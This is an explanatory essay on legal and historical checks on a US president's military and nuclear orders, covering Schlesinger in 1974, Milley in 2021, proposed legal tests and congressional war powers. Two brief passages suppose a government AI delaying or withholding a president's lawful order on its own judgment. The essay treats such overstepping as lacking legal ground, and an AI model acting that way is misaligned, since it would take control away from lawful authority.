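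Kehler came close to giving an official answer in his testimony. He said that as a young officer in a launch control center, he had relied on people above him to check that his targets were legal. McKeon said the system is meant to protect a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to make that decision. This division of labor is sensible, because the missiles would be useless as a deterrent if every crew assessed the president's mental health for itself.

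But it doesn't answer Hering's question, because a delusional president can still read out the right code and choose a lawful option. A senior officer who had just spoken to the president might well notice that something was wrong. Even then, the duty to refuse illegal orders would not clearly apply, because the law of armed conflict has no test for whether the person giving the order is sane.

### The 2025 video

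In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former national security officials, posted a video addressed to the military and the intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said "You can refuse illegal orders" in a clip quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Kelly's statements "seditious".

The Pentagon had leverage over Kelly because he draws a military pension. In January 2026 Hegseth formally censured him and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pay. According to the Free Speech Center's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), the letter of censure raised the possibility of criminal prosecution if Kelly kept making such statements. Besides the video, the letter cited Kelly's criticism of National Guard deployments in American cities, strikes on alleged drug boats, and the firing of admirals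 and generals.

Prosecutors also tried to charge the lawmakers over the video, but a Washington grand jury declined to indict them, as OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment for call to resist* (2026) reports. Kelly had sued, and on February 12 a federal judge, Richard Leon, blocked the Pentagon from punishing him while the case continued. The government appealed.

Forty-one former military leaders and a veterans' group filed a brief supporting Kelly. They argued that he had only restated "a settled principle of military law", according to *Kelly v. Hegseth*, a summary by States United, which helped represent them. They also said that many veterans were now staying out of public debate for fear of official reprisals.

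When the appeals court heard the case on May 7, Judge Florence Pan called Kelly's statement "a truism" that "nobody disputes" (Reason, 2026). The government's lawyer argued that Kelly's later criticism of the administration supported Hegseth's inference that Kelly was urging troops to disobey *lawful* orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. He also said that a retired officer who wants none of the obligations of military membership must give up the benefits.

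A serving general who told the president that a particular order was illegal would be in a much weaker position than Kelly, a senator with good lawyers who was talking about illegal orders in general. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the precedent the government relied on against Kelly, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an active-duty Army doctor who had said soldiers should refuse to fight in Vietnam.

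## What did Defense Secretary Schlesinger order in 1974?

In the summer of 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger probably told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to bring him White House orders before anyone acted on them. He feared that President Richard Nixon might use the military to stay in office, and he did not want to rely on individual officers to refuse such orders. Many accounts add that he made commanders clear any nuclear launch order with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, but the evidence for that is much weaker. People still cite the episode as a precedent, including for General Mark Milley's review of launch procedures in January 2021.

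### Nixon's last weeks

In 1972, Nixon's reelection committee organized a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building, and Nixon helped cover it up. According to The New Republic, his lawyer James St. Clair heard the most damaging passages of the White House tapes on July 30, 1974. Nixon resigned ten days later.

Some people in Washington had worried for months about what Nixon might do. TIME repeats a story that he alarmed his advisers by saying he could pick up the telephone "and in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead". Senator Alan Cranston reportedly warned Schlesinger about "a berserk President". In the spring, Joseph Laitin, a government spokesman, phoned Schlesinger to ask whether the president could order the use of nuclear weapons without going through the defense secretary. Before Schlesinger hung up, Laitin also advised him to find out which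 combat troops were nearest to the White House. According to a popular history of the episode by Blaine Taylor, Laitin said that Nixon had just knocked him over while running down a staircase, wild-eyed, with six Secret Service agents behind him.

Schlesinger had his own reasons to worry. Nixon's private channel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had caused mistrust under an earlier defense secretary, Melvin Laird, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. Schlesinger also distrusted the Marine commandant, General Robert Cushman, who had worked for Nixon in the 1950s. The nearest available troops were Marines, but only a ceremonial drill unit in Washington and officer trainees at Quantico, Virginia.

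Kissinger recalled that on August 2 the White House chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told him Nixon might need paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne Division to surround the White House and protect the president. Kissinger called this nonsense, and Haig said he agreed and only wanted him to know what ideas people were discussing. The historian Stanley Kutler rejects the Schlesinger story in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no evidence apart from Schlesinger's remarks that Nixon or his staff had considered military resistance, but Kissinger's recollection is at least some evidence that people near Nixon had talked about troops.

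### The wording of the instruction

The Executive Functions article *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* calls the historical record contested and gives two versions of Schlesinger's order. In one, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff not to execute any of the president's military orders without checking with him. In the other, he told military commanders to check a nuclear launch order with either him or Kissinger.

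Schlesinger could have instructed the chairman in a private conversation. The nuclear instruction would have had to reach commanders around the world, so one would expect more people to remember it and more written records to survive.

Schlesinger's account in a 1991 interview with Pentagon historians was narrower than either. He said that any White House order that "came in other than through me" was to go directly to him, and that nobody was to act on it. He wanted to protect the integrity of the chain of command. On this account, Nixon could still have sent an order through Schlesinger in the normal way.

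The narrow version, which asked officers to report any order that had bypassed Schlesinger, is much easier to defend than one requiring him to approve every presidential order. Military orders ordinarily passed through the defense secretary, so asking officers to report exceptions was close to routine administration. Requiring his approval would have given him a veto that no law provided. Even the narrow version went too far if it covered nuclear orders, because a president could lawfully order a launch without the secretary's agreement.

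### What the witnesses said

The story became public on August 25, 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned, when the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had kept "unusually close control over lines of command". According to TIME, an unnamed senior Pentagon official told the paper that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly to block the "constitutional process". The official called the concern hypothetical. Schlesinger said on the record that he had been careful not to interfere with the legal chain of command.

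The new president, Gerald Ford, was stunned to learn that the press reports came from comments Schlesinger himself had made at a press luncheon. The unnamed official was therefore either Schlesinger or someone who may have been repeating him, so the reports do little to corroborate Schlesinger's account.

The journalist Seymour Hersh published a longer version in the *Atlantic Monthly* nine years later. UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983) summarized it. Hersh wrote that Schlesinger had looked into which forces he could assemble to counter the Marines, and that the Joint Chiefs were skeptical of his fears.

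Two officers did describe the conversation with Brown, and Taylor quotes both, mostly without citing sources. Brown said the normal process would have prevented a secret order anyway, because any order to troops had to pass through a Pentagon command center. He said he would have had it in two minutes and been in the secretary's office 30 seconds later. He also said Schlesinger "had a responsibility to raise these sort of matters".

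Admiral James Holloway, who had just become head of the Navy, remembered Brown coming back from Schlesinger's office with shaking hands and reading out his notes. In Holloway's account, Schlesinger wanted all the Joint Chiefs to agree before anyone executed an order, which would have given the veto to the Joint Chiefs rather than Schlesinger. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* says that Schlesinger spoke to Brown "elliptically", which may explain why people understood him differently.

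Holloway's recollection is the best reason to think the conversation happened, because he had no wish to make Schlesinger look good. He said the chiefs "almost fell off [their] chairs", and that if anyone was thinking of a coup, it wasn't anyone in uniform.

Kutler's strongest point is that he found three messages to commanders but no order to check with Schlesinger. On August 8 Brown asked commanders for increased vigilance but also urged them not to be too eager to implement the order, a phrase that puzzled Kutler. The next day two messages that Kutler calls boilerplate went out under Schlesinger's name, one passing on Ford's thanks to the armed forces and the other promising Ford their loyalty.

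Kutler also interviewed senior officers in the 1980s. Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor as chairman, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous". General Bruce Palmer, who led the Readiness Command in Florida, found it insulting. But they were reacting to a message about loyalty to Ford, so we can't infer from their irritation whether Schlesinger had given Brown a private instruction two weeks earlier.

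### The search for a written order

The lack of written records is stronger evidence against the claim that Schlesinger instructed nuclear commanders than against the claim that he spoke to Brown. Some journalists argue that he would have thought it too risky to write such an order down. That makes sense if he spoke only to Brown, but it is hard to see how he could have instructed nuclear commanders abroad without sending them something.

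Garrett Graff, who wrote a 2022 history of Watergate, believes he has found a witness to such a message, a man who served in a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria in August 1974 and spoke anonymously. Axios' *First look* (2022) presents his account as confirmation that Schlesinger restricted Nixon's access to nuclear weapons. But in the witness's paraphrase, the order said that "no troops shall be deployed" unless Kissinger co-signed, and it did not mention a nuclear launch. The witness was also recalling it almost 50 years later.

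It also seems strange that Schlesinger would give Kissinger the power to approve troop movements. The two were feuding, and in June 1974 Schlesinger had told his staff to accept no guidance "under the sun" from the State Department. He might, however, have put the quarrel aside in an emergency.

At least one written nuclear instruction survives from those days. On August 9, Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum that put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. But archivists are more likely to have a president's formal memorandum than a defense secretary's secret order against a president.

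The Pentagon's historians have become more confident over time. Poole (2015), in *The Decline of Détente*, a study for the Pentagon's Historical Office, wrote of "rumors" and noted that Ford had received assurances that nobody had taken any such measures. The later official history, the OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, accepts that Schlesinger acted. Its final chapter describes a "scheme" under which he would vet and potentially cancel White House orders, which is broader than the account in the 1991 interview quoted in its first chapter. That first chapter's notes cite Ford's memoir, Schlesinger's interview and Poole, so the Pentagon's endorsement adds little new evidence.

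According to a separate story, an aide left the nuclear "football" at the White House when Nixon flew home to California on August 9. Coffee or Die, a military magazine, quotes Graff as saying that Nixon never noticed. Leaving it behind would have been part of the handover to Ford, and it does not show that Schlesinger had interfered earlier.

In April 2026 a similar claim circulated that a general had blocked President Trump's access to the nuclear codes. No corroboration has come to light. The Schlesinger story, by contrast, includes a named official's account of his own actions.

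### What the check could have stopped

Schlesinger's instruction was best suited to orders from someone with no authority to give them. If Haig had called a Marine commander and claimed to speak for Nixon, the commander would only have had to wait until a call to Schlesinger exposed the problem. Waiting might also have been enough if Nixon had given an order late at night and regretted it in the morning.

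Two and a half minutes, Brown's estimate, would have been fast enough to stop a company of Marines but might have been too slow to stop a nuclear launch. Officers today can reportedly turn a president's order into a launch message in about a minute, although the process may have been slower in 1974. The duty officers in the command center would also have had to know about the check to stop a launch, and there is no mention in these accounts of anyone telling them.

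The nuclear version would also have made retaliation less reliable, because commanders might not have been able to reach Schlesinger or Kissinger during a Soviet attack. Schlesinger reportedly worried that a hostile power might take advantage of the crisis, so he had a strong reason to avoid this problem.

### If Nixon had insisted

The check depended on commanders obeying the defense secretary over the president. If Nixon had called a commander himself and repeated an order, the commander would have had to decide whom to obey, and Nixon had the stronger legal claim. An account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) calls Schlesinger's instruction "completely extralegal". A commander could have refused a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to arrest Congress, without Schlesinger's permission.

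A government AI with the same secret instruction could delay the president's order until the secretary replied, but it would have no legal ground to keep delaying once the president had confirmed the order.

Nixon had already shown that he could outlast a reluctant defense secretary. In 1969 Laird tried to delay an order for a nuclear alert by making excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping Nixon would forget about it. Nixon persisted, and B-52 bombers took off with thermonuclear weapons on board. One came dangerously close to an accident.

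Nixon could also have dismissed Schlesinger. In October 1973 he had ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox. Richardson and his deputy resigned instead, but the next official in line fired Cox that evening. Schlesinger's deputy was William Clements, who got on far better with Nixon than with Schlesinger. If Clements had taken over, he would have had the power to approve Nixon's orders.

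Taylor thinks Nixon could have brought troops to Washington this way and that the Joint Chiefs would have gone along, though he doubts the soldiers would have fired on anyone. Holloway was more optimistic. He said the chiefs had an average of 40 years' experience and "would have found a way to make sure that the right thing happened", but he did not say how. Schlesinger feared he would have to send in the Army to confront the Marines, which he said would have been "a bloody mess".

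### The cost of secrecy

Schlesinger had a good reason for secrecy, since Nixon would probably have fired him for announcing the check. But a check Nixon didn't know about couldn't deter him. If he had known that he needed Schlesinger's consent, he might have dropped a bad idea or at least discussed it first. Instead, he would have discovered the check only when an order failed to go through, probably in the middle of a crisis.

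Secrecy also prevented anyone from deciding whether Schlesinger should have this power. Congress had not voted on it, no court could review it, and Ford, the incoming president, had heard that it did not exist. He called Schlesinger's conduct "inexcusable" and later said he had considered removing him, but kept him on for continuity.

A defense secretary who can quietly hold up a dangerous president's orders can do the same to any president. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Ford came to believe that Schlesinger had deliberately ignored his orders during the crisis. Ford fired him that November, after they had also quarreled over the defense budget.

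## What did General Milley do in 2020 and 2021, and was it lawful?

General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019 to 2023. The chairman is the highest-ranking officer in the US military but has no command authority. In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, Milley twice assured a Chinese general that the United States was not about to attack, told the Speaker of the House that nobody could launch nuclear weapons illegally, and reviewed the launch procedures with officers at the Pentagon. Most of this was probably lawful. The doubt concerns a few of his statements, and accounts of them differ.

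Milley gave his own version in two memoranda to Congress and in sworn testimony, which is in the official transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). The other main version is *Peril* (2023), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, which was first published in September 2021, the month he testified. It describes Milley's private thoughts in detail. Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* reported that even some of his friends were cringing at the perception that he had helped several authors on "deep background". If he did, some of the differences between the two versions are differences between what he told reporters and what he later told Congress.

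### Two calls to China

In the autumn of 2020, some people in Beijing feared that Trump would start a conflict with China to win reelection. In *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, Milley traces this fear to August, when Chinese scholars began to voice it. By late September, Chinese state media were speculating about an "October Surprise".

On October 22, Defense Secretary Mark Esper directed Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. According to Axios, Esper also had his policy staff send Beijing a reassuring message and put off a military exercise in Asia until after the election. Milley spoke to Li by secure video on October 30, with eight people sitting in. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his message was "We are not going to attack you."

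The second call was on January 8, 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. Woodward and Costa write that Milley placed an "urgent call" on a "back-channel line" at 7:03 that morning, which makes the call sound like a reaction to the riot. Milley's timeline shows that his staff had been trying to arrange another call since early November. On December 31 the Chinese proposed January 8 or January 15, and on January 4, two days before the riot, the two sides agreed on January 8. Milley adds that the video link took days or weeks to set up through the US embassy in Beijing, and that he had no other way to reach Li.

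The riot did change what Li and Milley discussed. Woodward and Costa write that Li asked whether the United States was collapsing, and Milley answered that it was "100 percent steady". They call his answer misleading because he privately thought the riot had been a coup attempt.

### The reported promise to warn Li

The most damaging line in Woodward's book comes from Milley's October call. PBS's *New Woodward book says top U.S. officer feared Trump could order China strike* quotes it as "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." If Milley meant that literally, he was offering to reveal an American military operation in advance.

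*America needs to know exactly what General Milley said to his "Chinese counterpart"* (2021), an essay on a Duke University website, doubted the report, arguing that no American officer would put the attacking troops in such danger. It also called it disconcerting that Milley had not personally denied the report.

The Washington Examiner's *Milley under fire* (2021) reports that Milley gave his version to a House committee two weeks later. He said he had told Li there would be no war, and that if one were coming, tensions would build and senior officials would be calling back and forth. He had then added, "Hell, General, I'll probably give you a call." He insisted that he would never tip off an enemy.

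So Milley did mention a call, but predicting that generals would talk during a crisis reveals much less than promising to warn. KEYT reports another line from the book that supports the milder reading, in which Milley told Li that before any war "there's going to be a buildup", as there always had been. That only makes sense as an argument that a surprise attack was implausible. The exact words still matter, but when Milley testified, the Pentagon had not committed to releasing a transcript, according to Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials*.

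### Who knew about the calls

Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his staff had coordinated with the defense secretary's staff before and after both calls. Eleven people attended the January call. He said he personally told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about it soon afterward, and then briefed the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller.

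Miller, who had replaced Esper in November, called for Milley's resignation. He said he "did not and would not ever authorize" secret calls to Li, according to Fox News' *Trump acting defense sec Miller says he did not authorize Milley China calls*. But he also told Politico that Milley had almost certainly mentioned the January call in advance, probably in a "perfunctory exchange". The South China Morning Post's *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made 'secret' calls to Chinese leaders exaggerated* includes that interview and cites a former official who said he was in the room when Milley asked Miller's permission. Both of Miller's statements can be true if he approved a routine call without asking what Milley would say. Costa himself told Good Morning America that the calls "were not secret".

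John Ratcliffe, Trump's director of national intelligence, said there was "no concerning intelligence" that merited a call, according to The Washington Times (2021). People close to Pompeo and to the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said neither man had heard of any. Milley has the better evidence. Three sources described the intelligence to Axios, and in his own timeline, a Chinese military spokesperson publicly discussed the "October Surprise" rumors the day before the first call.

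It is much less clear whether anyone told Trump. Axios could not establish whether the Pentagon had informed him or the White House in October. Milley testified that he was "certain" Trump did not intend to attack China, and he was probably right. But he and Esper described the president's intentions to a rival power, apparently without asking Trump.

### Speaker Pelosi's call

Later on January 8, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned Milley to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. She called him because the Senate had never confirmed Miller as defense secretary. According to *Trump should not be able to use nuclear weapons due to unfitness* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2021), Markey and Representative James McGovern, both Democrats, asked Miller and Milley the same day to pledge to reject any order from Trump to use nuclear weapons.

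In his memorandum *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) wrote that he described the launch process only in general terms because the line was unclassified. He told Pelosi that the president alone could order a launch but did not carry it out alone, and that there was no chance of an "illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch". He testified that he also told her he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health.

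In what Woodward and Costa describe as a transcript, Milley promises much more. He tells Pelosi that "we're not going to allow anything crazy, illegal, immoral or unethical to happen". He concedes that he has "no direct authority" but says he has "a lot of ability to prevent bad things". Pelosi asks who would decide what was illegal, and he does not really answer. When she calls Trump crazy, he replies, "I agree with you on everything." Sources on Capitol Hill confirmed that reply to PBS, according to *Why Milley secretly secured nuclear codes, called China in final days of Trump presidency*.

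Milley was entitled to explain the procedures to Speaker Pelosi, but not to promise that he would stop an order for being crazy or immoral, because an officer's duty to refuse covers only illegal orders. He may have been trying to calm her down, but she had asked what he would do, and he described a veto he did not have.

### The meeting about launch procedures

After Pelosi's call, Milley gathered some officers in his office. By his account, it was a short meeting with the vice chairman, several senior staff officers and the watch officer from the National Military Command Center, which would send out any launch order. He says they met to "refresh" their knowledge of procedures that the staff practiced daily, and that he immediately told Miller about the call.

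In Woodward and Costa's much tenser account, Milley tells a one-star officer and several colonels, most of whom have never been in his office, to follow the procedure "no matter what you're told" and to make sure he is on the call. If anything seems doubtful or irregular, they are to phone him directly before acting. He says this applies to any order for military action, not just a nuclear launch. He looks each officer in the eye and asks, "Got it?" In the book, Milley thinks of this as "pulling a Schlesinger", after the defense secretary who reportedly asked to see Nixon's orders in 1974.

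Milley's defense depends on the difference between the chain of command and the chain of communication, which carries advice but no authority. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he knew he was not in the chain of command but that presidential directives put him in the chain of communication. He noted that a plan signed by Trump sent the president's communications with commanders through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". He added that the procedures for nuclear weapons required a decision conference, where he, a lawyer and others would discuss whether the order was legal and proportionate.

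On this reading, Milley asked the officers only to follow the Trump administration's existing rules. An order that arrived without the usual conference might be a mistake or a fake, so a duty officer would be right to check it, and the chairman is an obvious person to call.

But being on the call only gave Milley a chance to object. The phrase "unless otherwise directed" lets a president bypass the chairman for ordinary military orders. It is less clear whether a president could waive the nuclear conference on the spot, but the directives that require it are the president's own. If Trump had reached the command center, proved his identity, and told the officers to go ahead without Milley, but they had kept waiting for him, Milley would in effect have been in the chain of command.

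Advice from someone as senior as Milley can be almost as effective as an order. After the January call with Li, according to Woodward and Costa, Milley phoned the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific. He said, "I can't tell you what to do", and suggested that the admiral reconsider some upcoming exercises that might provoke China. The admiral postponed them immediately. Milley had given no order, and the admiral had the authority to decide, but he probably would not have acted so fast on a colonel's suggestion.

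### The argument over civilian control

Trump and other Republicans accused Milley of treason. The charge is weak because the Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or giving aid and comfort to its enemies, and the country was not at war with China. Also, neither version of events includes an order from Trump that Milley disobeyed.

The stronger complaint is about civilian control. Senator Marco Rubio, quoted by Axios, said Milley had treated the military's judgment as more stable than the president's and had set "a dangerous precedent". Townhall (2024) argued that the Constitution gives ultimate command to the president alone, so an officer who disregards that authority breaks the oath to support the Constitution. Woodward and Costa write that Milley was sure Trump had gone into "serious mental decline". The precedent does seem dangerous, because another general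 could decide the same about a president who wanted to make peace and quietly ask to be consulted before any troops withdrew.

Alexander Vindman, the Army officer who reported Trump's pressure on Ukraine in 2019, thought Milley should have resigned instead. In *The Good Officer?* (2022), the law professor John Dehn replies that Milley could reasonably have believed that resigning would make it easier for Trump to misuse the military. Trump had just filled several senior Pentagon posts with loyalists, so he might well have chosen a more compliant chairman too.

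Milley's defenders have a good answer on the China calls, which he made under Pentagon policy and, in October, on Esper's direct instruction. They defend the Pelosi call and the meeting more by pointing to the circumstances. Dehn quotes Tom Nichols of the Naval War College, who thought that Milley had overstepped his authority and that "we should be glad for it". Nichols argued that the Constitution has no provision for controlling nuclear weapons while a president is losing his mind and trying to overthrow the government. He thereby concedes most of what the critics say about the law.

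### What happened to Milley

At the House hearing, Representative Vicky Hartzler told Milley that his remark to Li was worthy of resignation. Representative Matt Gaetz asked whether he would resign, and Milley replied, "I serve at the pleasure of the president", according to the Washington Examiner. President Joe Biden kept him on, and Milley retired at the end of his term in September 2023. That month Trump wrote on social media that in times gone by the punishment for Milley's dealings with China would have been death.

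On January 20, 2025, hours before leaving office, Biden gave Milley a preemptive pardon. The new administration turned to penalties that a pardon could not prevent. The Pentagon took down Milley's portrait that day. About a week later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail, suspended his security clearance, and told the Pentagon's inspector general to review his conduct so that Hegseth could decide whether to reconsider his retirement rank. A year later, Hegseth also threatened Senator Mark Kelly's rank.

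Because of the pardon, a criminal court will probably never rule on what Milley did, and other officers have learned from his case mainly what a later president may do to them.

### Dehn's test of "constitutional necessity"

Dehn looks for a standard for judging officials in Milley's position, starting from an 1810 letter by Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson argued that obeying the written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one. He concluded that an officer with great responsibilities may have to break the law in an emergency, at his own risk, and then "throw himself on the justice of his country".

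Dehn combines this with the necessity defense in criminal law, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to avert a clear and imminent danger. The person must reasonably expect the act to work, have no effective legal alternative, and cause less harm than the act prevents. Dehn loosens the imminence requirement so that an official could act earlier if the possible harm were very large, but he thinks a military coup would almost always do more constitutional damage than it prevented.

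He expanded the idea in a law review article, Dehn (2024), in *The Good Officer*. In that version, an official who resists or disobeys a presidential order has to meet two conditions:

1. The official must reasonably believe, "to a moral certainty", that carrying out the order or plan would clearly violate the Constitution or federal law, or would seriously undermine constitutional principles "of the highest order".
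2. The official may take only measures that do less constitutional harm than the order would, that are necessary to stop it, and that are likely to work, at least for long enough to let others intervene.

The official must also understand the full factual and legal context, which rules out almost everyone except a few people at the top. This defense would be open to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs but not to a missile crew.

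Dehn's test goes beyond the ordinary duty to refuse an illegal order. It also covers orders he calls "constitutionally corrupt", which are within a president's powers but would probably undermine principles the president must protect. He suggests that reasonable steps to prevent a president from starting "an unnecessary war" would pass the test. This would help with some lawful but reckless orders. It is also the part of the test that should most worry believers in civilian control, since people usually disagree about whether a war is necessary.

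Milley's assurance that the United States would not attack does not need this defense, because Esper had told him to give it. A real promise to warn China would fail the test. Milley testified under oath that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack, so he cannot also have been certain that Trump had an unlawful plan for him to prevent. The promise would also fail because warning the target is about the most harmful way to stop an attack.

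Milley also doesn't need an excuse for explaining the launch procedures to Pelosi. His broader guarantee is harder to excuse under Dehn's test, which requires a serious constitutional violation, because it covered anything "crazy" or "immoral." But making that promise on the phone was not disobedience, so the test would apply only if he had tried to keep it.

The meeting is the closest case. If Milley only reminded people of the rules, he needs no defense. If he told them to hold irregular orders until they had called him, the measure itself fits the second condition well, because a phone call is a small intrusion and would have given others time to step in.

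Milley's actions are hard to defend under the first condition. Woodward and Costa write that he was guarding against "the absolute darkest moment of theoretical possibility", which is far from moral certainty. Dehn could reply that Milley needed to be certain only that an unprovoked nuclear strike would be unconstitutional, not that Trump was about to order one. That reply works for a nuclear strike but not for an instruction about every military order, because most of those orders would have been lawful.

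Dehn is more sympathetic to Milley. He thinks Milley took limited precautions against rash acts that many people found plausible, though he admits that without more information nobody can judge whether Milley's beliefs were reasonable.

### Maurer's safe harbor

Even an officer who passes Dehn's test learns this only afterward, from Congress, a jury or public opinion. Dan Maurer, a law professor and former Army lawyer, wants Congress to set out beforehand what such an officer may do. His 2025 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, proposes a safe harbor for senior officers. He is mainly concerned with presidents who use troops against the public at home, but he treats Milley's conflict with Trump as proof that such a clash can happen.

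The safe harbor would start with something like Dehn's defense. Maurer notes that Dehn doesn't explain how an officer would know which principles are "of the highest order", or what to do when two of them conflict. Maurer therefore adds a procedure in which a senior officer who receives an apparently unlawful or unconstitutional order would first advise the civilian superior against it. If the superior persisted or refused to hear the advice, the officer would promptly report the order to Congress. Maurer suggests sending the report to the chair and ranking member of the House and Senate armed services committees. The ranking member leads the minority party on a committee, so the president's party could not easily suppress the report.

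Under Maurer's proposal, an officer who resigned in good faith over such an order would keep their retirement benefits, and the resignation would not count as a dereliction of duty. The proposal would also state that officers gain no law enforcement power over civilian officials. Maurer has in mind an appeal from August 2020, when two retired officers publicly urged Milley to have troops remove Trump from the White House if he lost the election and would not leave.

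Maurer explains where an officer's loyalty lies by borrowing from the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers. Under Rule 1.13, a company lawyer's client is the company, not the executives who give the instructions. If the chief executive plans something illegal that would seriously harm the company, the lawyer generally has to take the matter to someone higher, if necessary to the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may sometimes reveal it to outsiders. Maurer argues that a general likewise serves the republic and the *office* of the president, and owes no personal loyalty to whoever holds it.

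The corporate analogy explains why an officer can object to a president's order without being disloyal. It is less useful for deciding where to take the objection, because a company's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, but the four legislators on Maurer's list could not overrule or dismiss a president. They could hold hearings, alert their colleagues or go public, but the order would remain in force in the meantime.

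The safe harbor would not have covered Milley in January 2021 either. It applies only after an officer has received an order and the superior has rejected the officer's advice, and Milley was preparing for an order that never came. But it might have let him give Pelosi a better answer. He could have said that he would advise against an unlawful order and report it to Congress if the president persisted, instead of promising to prevent it.

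Dehn doubts Congress could do much with such a report. In a passage Maurer quotes, he calls Congress "a deliberative body" that cannot check an impending abuse in real time and often lacks the will to try. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, for example, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Removing a president takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

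The president's lawyers can also obstruct the report. Dehn gives the example of the 2019 whistleblower complaint about Trump and Ukraine. The law required the acting director of national intelligence to send it to Congress, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion rejecting the inspector general's conclusions about it. Maurer's version would be harder to block because the officer would report directly to the committee leaders.

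How much Dehn's objection matters depends on the order. A president who sends troops into American cities needs days to move them and may keep them there for months. In that time, legislators could force a public debate and someone could challenge the order in court. A nuclear launch might be over before the officer could brief any committee chair.

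## Who stands above a US president in law?

Nobody in the executive branch can overrule the president. The Supreme Court said something close to this in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). During the War of 1812, President James Madison called on the New York militia, and a militiaman named Jacob Mott did not turn up. A court-martial fined him $96. When he didn't pay, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his property, and Mott sued to get it back.

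A 1795 law let the president call out the militia if the country faced invasion or "imminent danger of invasion". Mott's side argued, among other things, that nobody had shown the danger existed. Justice Joseph Story answered for the Court that only the president could judge this, and that his decision was "conclusive upon all other persons". Story thought an enemy might succeed while soldiers stopped to weigh the evidence. The law did not provide for any appeal from the president's judgment, or for "any right in subordinate officers to review his decision".

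In *Mott*, a statute had given the president a factual question to decide, and the Court held that his answer bound everyone below him. It did not hold that a president may order whatever he likes. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court had made a navy captain pay damages for seizing a ship on instructions from John Adams's administration, because Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports and this one was coming *from* one. Judges have also become less willing to treat *Mott* as ruling out review of a president's decision. In June 2025 a federal appeals court said it could review Donald Trump's decision to use the National Guard in Los Angeles, but only very deferentially.

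An officer therefore has good grounds to refuse an order that Congress has forbidden, but much weaker grounds if he only disagrees with the president's reading of the intelligence. A government AI that held back a strike because it doubted an attack was imminent would be doing what Story said subordinates could not do. No statute gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, so *Mott* applies to a launch order only by analogy, but Story's worry about delay is even more serious in that case.

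Story thought the protection against a bad president lay in frequent elections and the "watchfulness of the representatives of the nation", both of which are outside the executive. Congress, the courts, and the vice president acting with the cabinet can each override a president, but only for particular purposes.

### What Congress can do

Only Congress can declare war, and it last did so in 1942. Since then presidents have either asked for a narrower authorization, as George W. Bush did before invading Iraq, or claimed that they didn't need one. Congress's power to refuse authorization doesn't stop a president who goes to war without asking for it.

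Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973 to deal with this. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally has to stop after 60 days unless Congress has authorized the operation. Congress can also order the forces out sooner. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains the two ways of doing so, each of which has a serious weakness:

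- **A concurrent resolution** needs a majority in both chambers and never goes to the president. Any member can introduce one. A committee is supposed to report it within 15 days, and the chamber to vote within three more. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can create legal duties only by passing something the president has a chance to veto. No court has applied that ruling to the War Powers Resolution, but most lawyers think it makes a concurrent resolution unenforceable.
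- **A joint resolution** has the force of law, but the president can veto it. One senator can force a vote on bringing it out of committee after ten days. The House has no such fast track, so a hostile Speaker can hold it up unless 218 members sign a petition.

Congress can also stop paying for a war. In June 1973, Nixon vetoed an immediate ban on funds for bombing Cambodia, then accepted one that took effect on August 15, and the bombing ended that day. The president can veto a spending ban like any other bill. Refusing *new* money is easier, because either chamber can do that by not passing a bill. But this takes months to have much effect, and a nuclear launch would need no new money.

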